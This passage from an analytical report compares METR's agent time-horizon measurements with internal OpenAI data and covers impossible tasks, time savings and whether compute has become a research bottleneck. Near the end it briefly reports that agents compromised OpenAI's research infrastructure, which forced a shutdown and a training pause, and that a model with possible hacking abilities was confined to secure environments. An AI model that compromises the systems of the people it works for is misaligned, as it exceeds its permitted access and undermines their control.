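Part of the gap may come from differences in how well the people doing the tasks know the code. METR times people who are new to the code, and on a few tasks these people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a task it estimates at 2.2 hours might take one of METR's testers between 11 and 40 hours. That could account for most or all of the 12-fold gap. However, OpenAI's classifier may have estimated times for a less experienced person, and the ratio may be different for AI research.

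The standards for success differ too. METR gives an agent complete instructions and grades the result automatically. An OpenAI researcher may start with a vague request, then add details or change the goal after seeing the first result, and either change prevents the task from counting as an unaided success. OpenAI's figures are therefore a better guide to how long people can leave an agent alone in ordinary research, but they reflect how researchers give instructions as well as what the models can do.

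The choice of models explains some of the largest ratios. Naam's ratios are about four times as high for the leading models on 1 September as for models matched to the internal data. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published comparable figures on how often its agents succeed, which Naam criticises.

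Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to fix a program without giving it a file it needs, or to get a method to work when it can't. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its set, but a company's records include whatever people asked for.

Impossible tasks lower a model's measured 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, the model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon falls to about 20 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 5.3 hours. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect model cannot score above 80%, so improving the model further will not lengthen its 80% horizon.

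Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows what share of the tasks are impossible, so impossible tasks may explain much or very little of Naam's gap. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as how long a company can leave an agent unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that the models have stopped improving quickly, because OpenAI's unaided success rates on the longer tasks rose a great deal.

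An unreliable agent can also save a lot of time. If a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks, then at OpenAI's October rate of 46% the agent completes between four and five, which would have taken the researcher about 14 hours. If writing each request and checking the result takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends just over three hours and saves more than ten. If it takes an hour and a half, the researcher spends 15 hours and loses time. Whether agents speed up research therefore depends as much on how easily people can spot failures as on how often the agents succeed.

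### Has research reached a bottleneck?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Naam's. Davidson argues that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though growth in computing power did not speed up. Some economists expect faster research labour to make little difference unless computing power also grows faster, because researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the strongest version of this bottleneck argument is wrong.

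It also suggests that AI research differs from the ordinary software work that Demirer and colleagues studied, where a large increase in code led to only a small increase in releases. Agents at AI companies may speed up more of the process, since they monitor experiments and solve technical problems as well as writing code. Researchers can also learn from an experiment without turning it into a finished product that customers want.

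Davidson does not expect the acceleration to continue automatically. Computing power could become a bottleneck later, especially if some improvements work only in very large models and researchers cannot discover them through small experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, but outsiders cannot judge how strong it is because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

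By early August, computing power was probably limiting how much researchers at OpenAI could do. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to use the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

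Agents can also cause delays. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Making agents safe to use may therefore take up some of the time they save.

Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over all AI research, even if each improvement in AI does not make the next one come faster.
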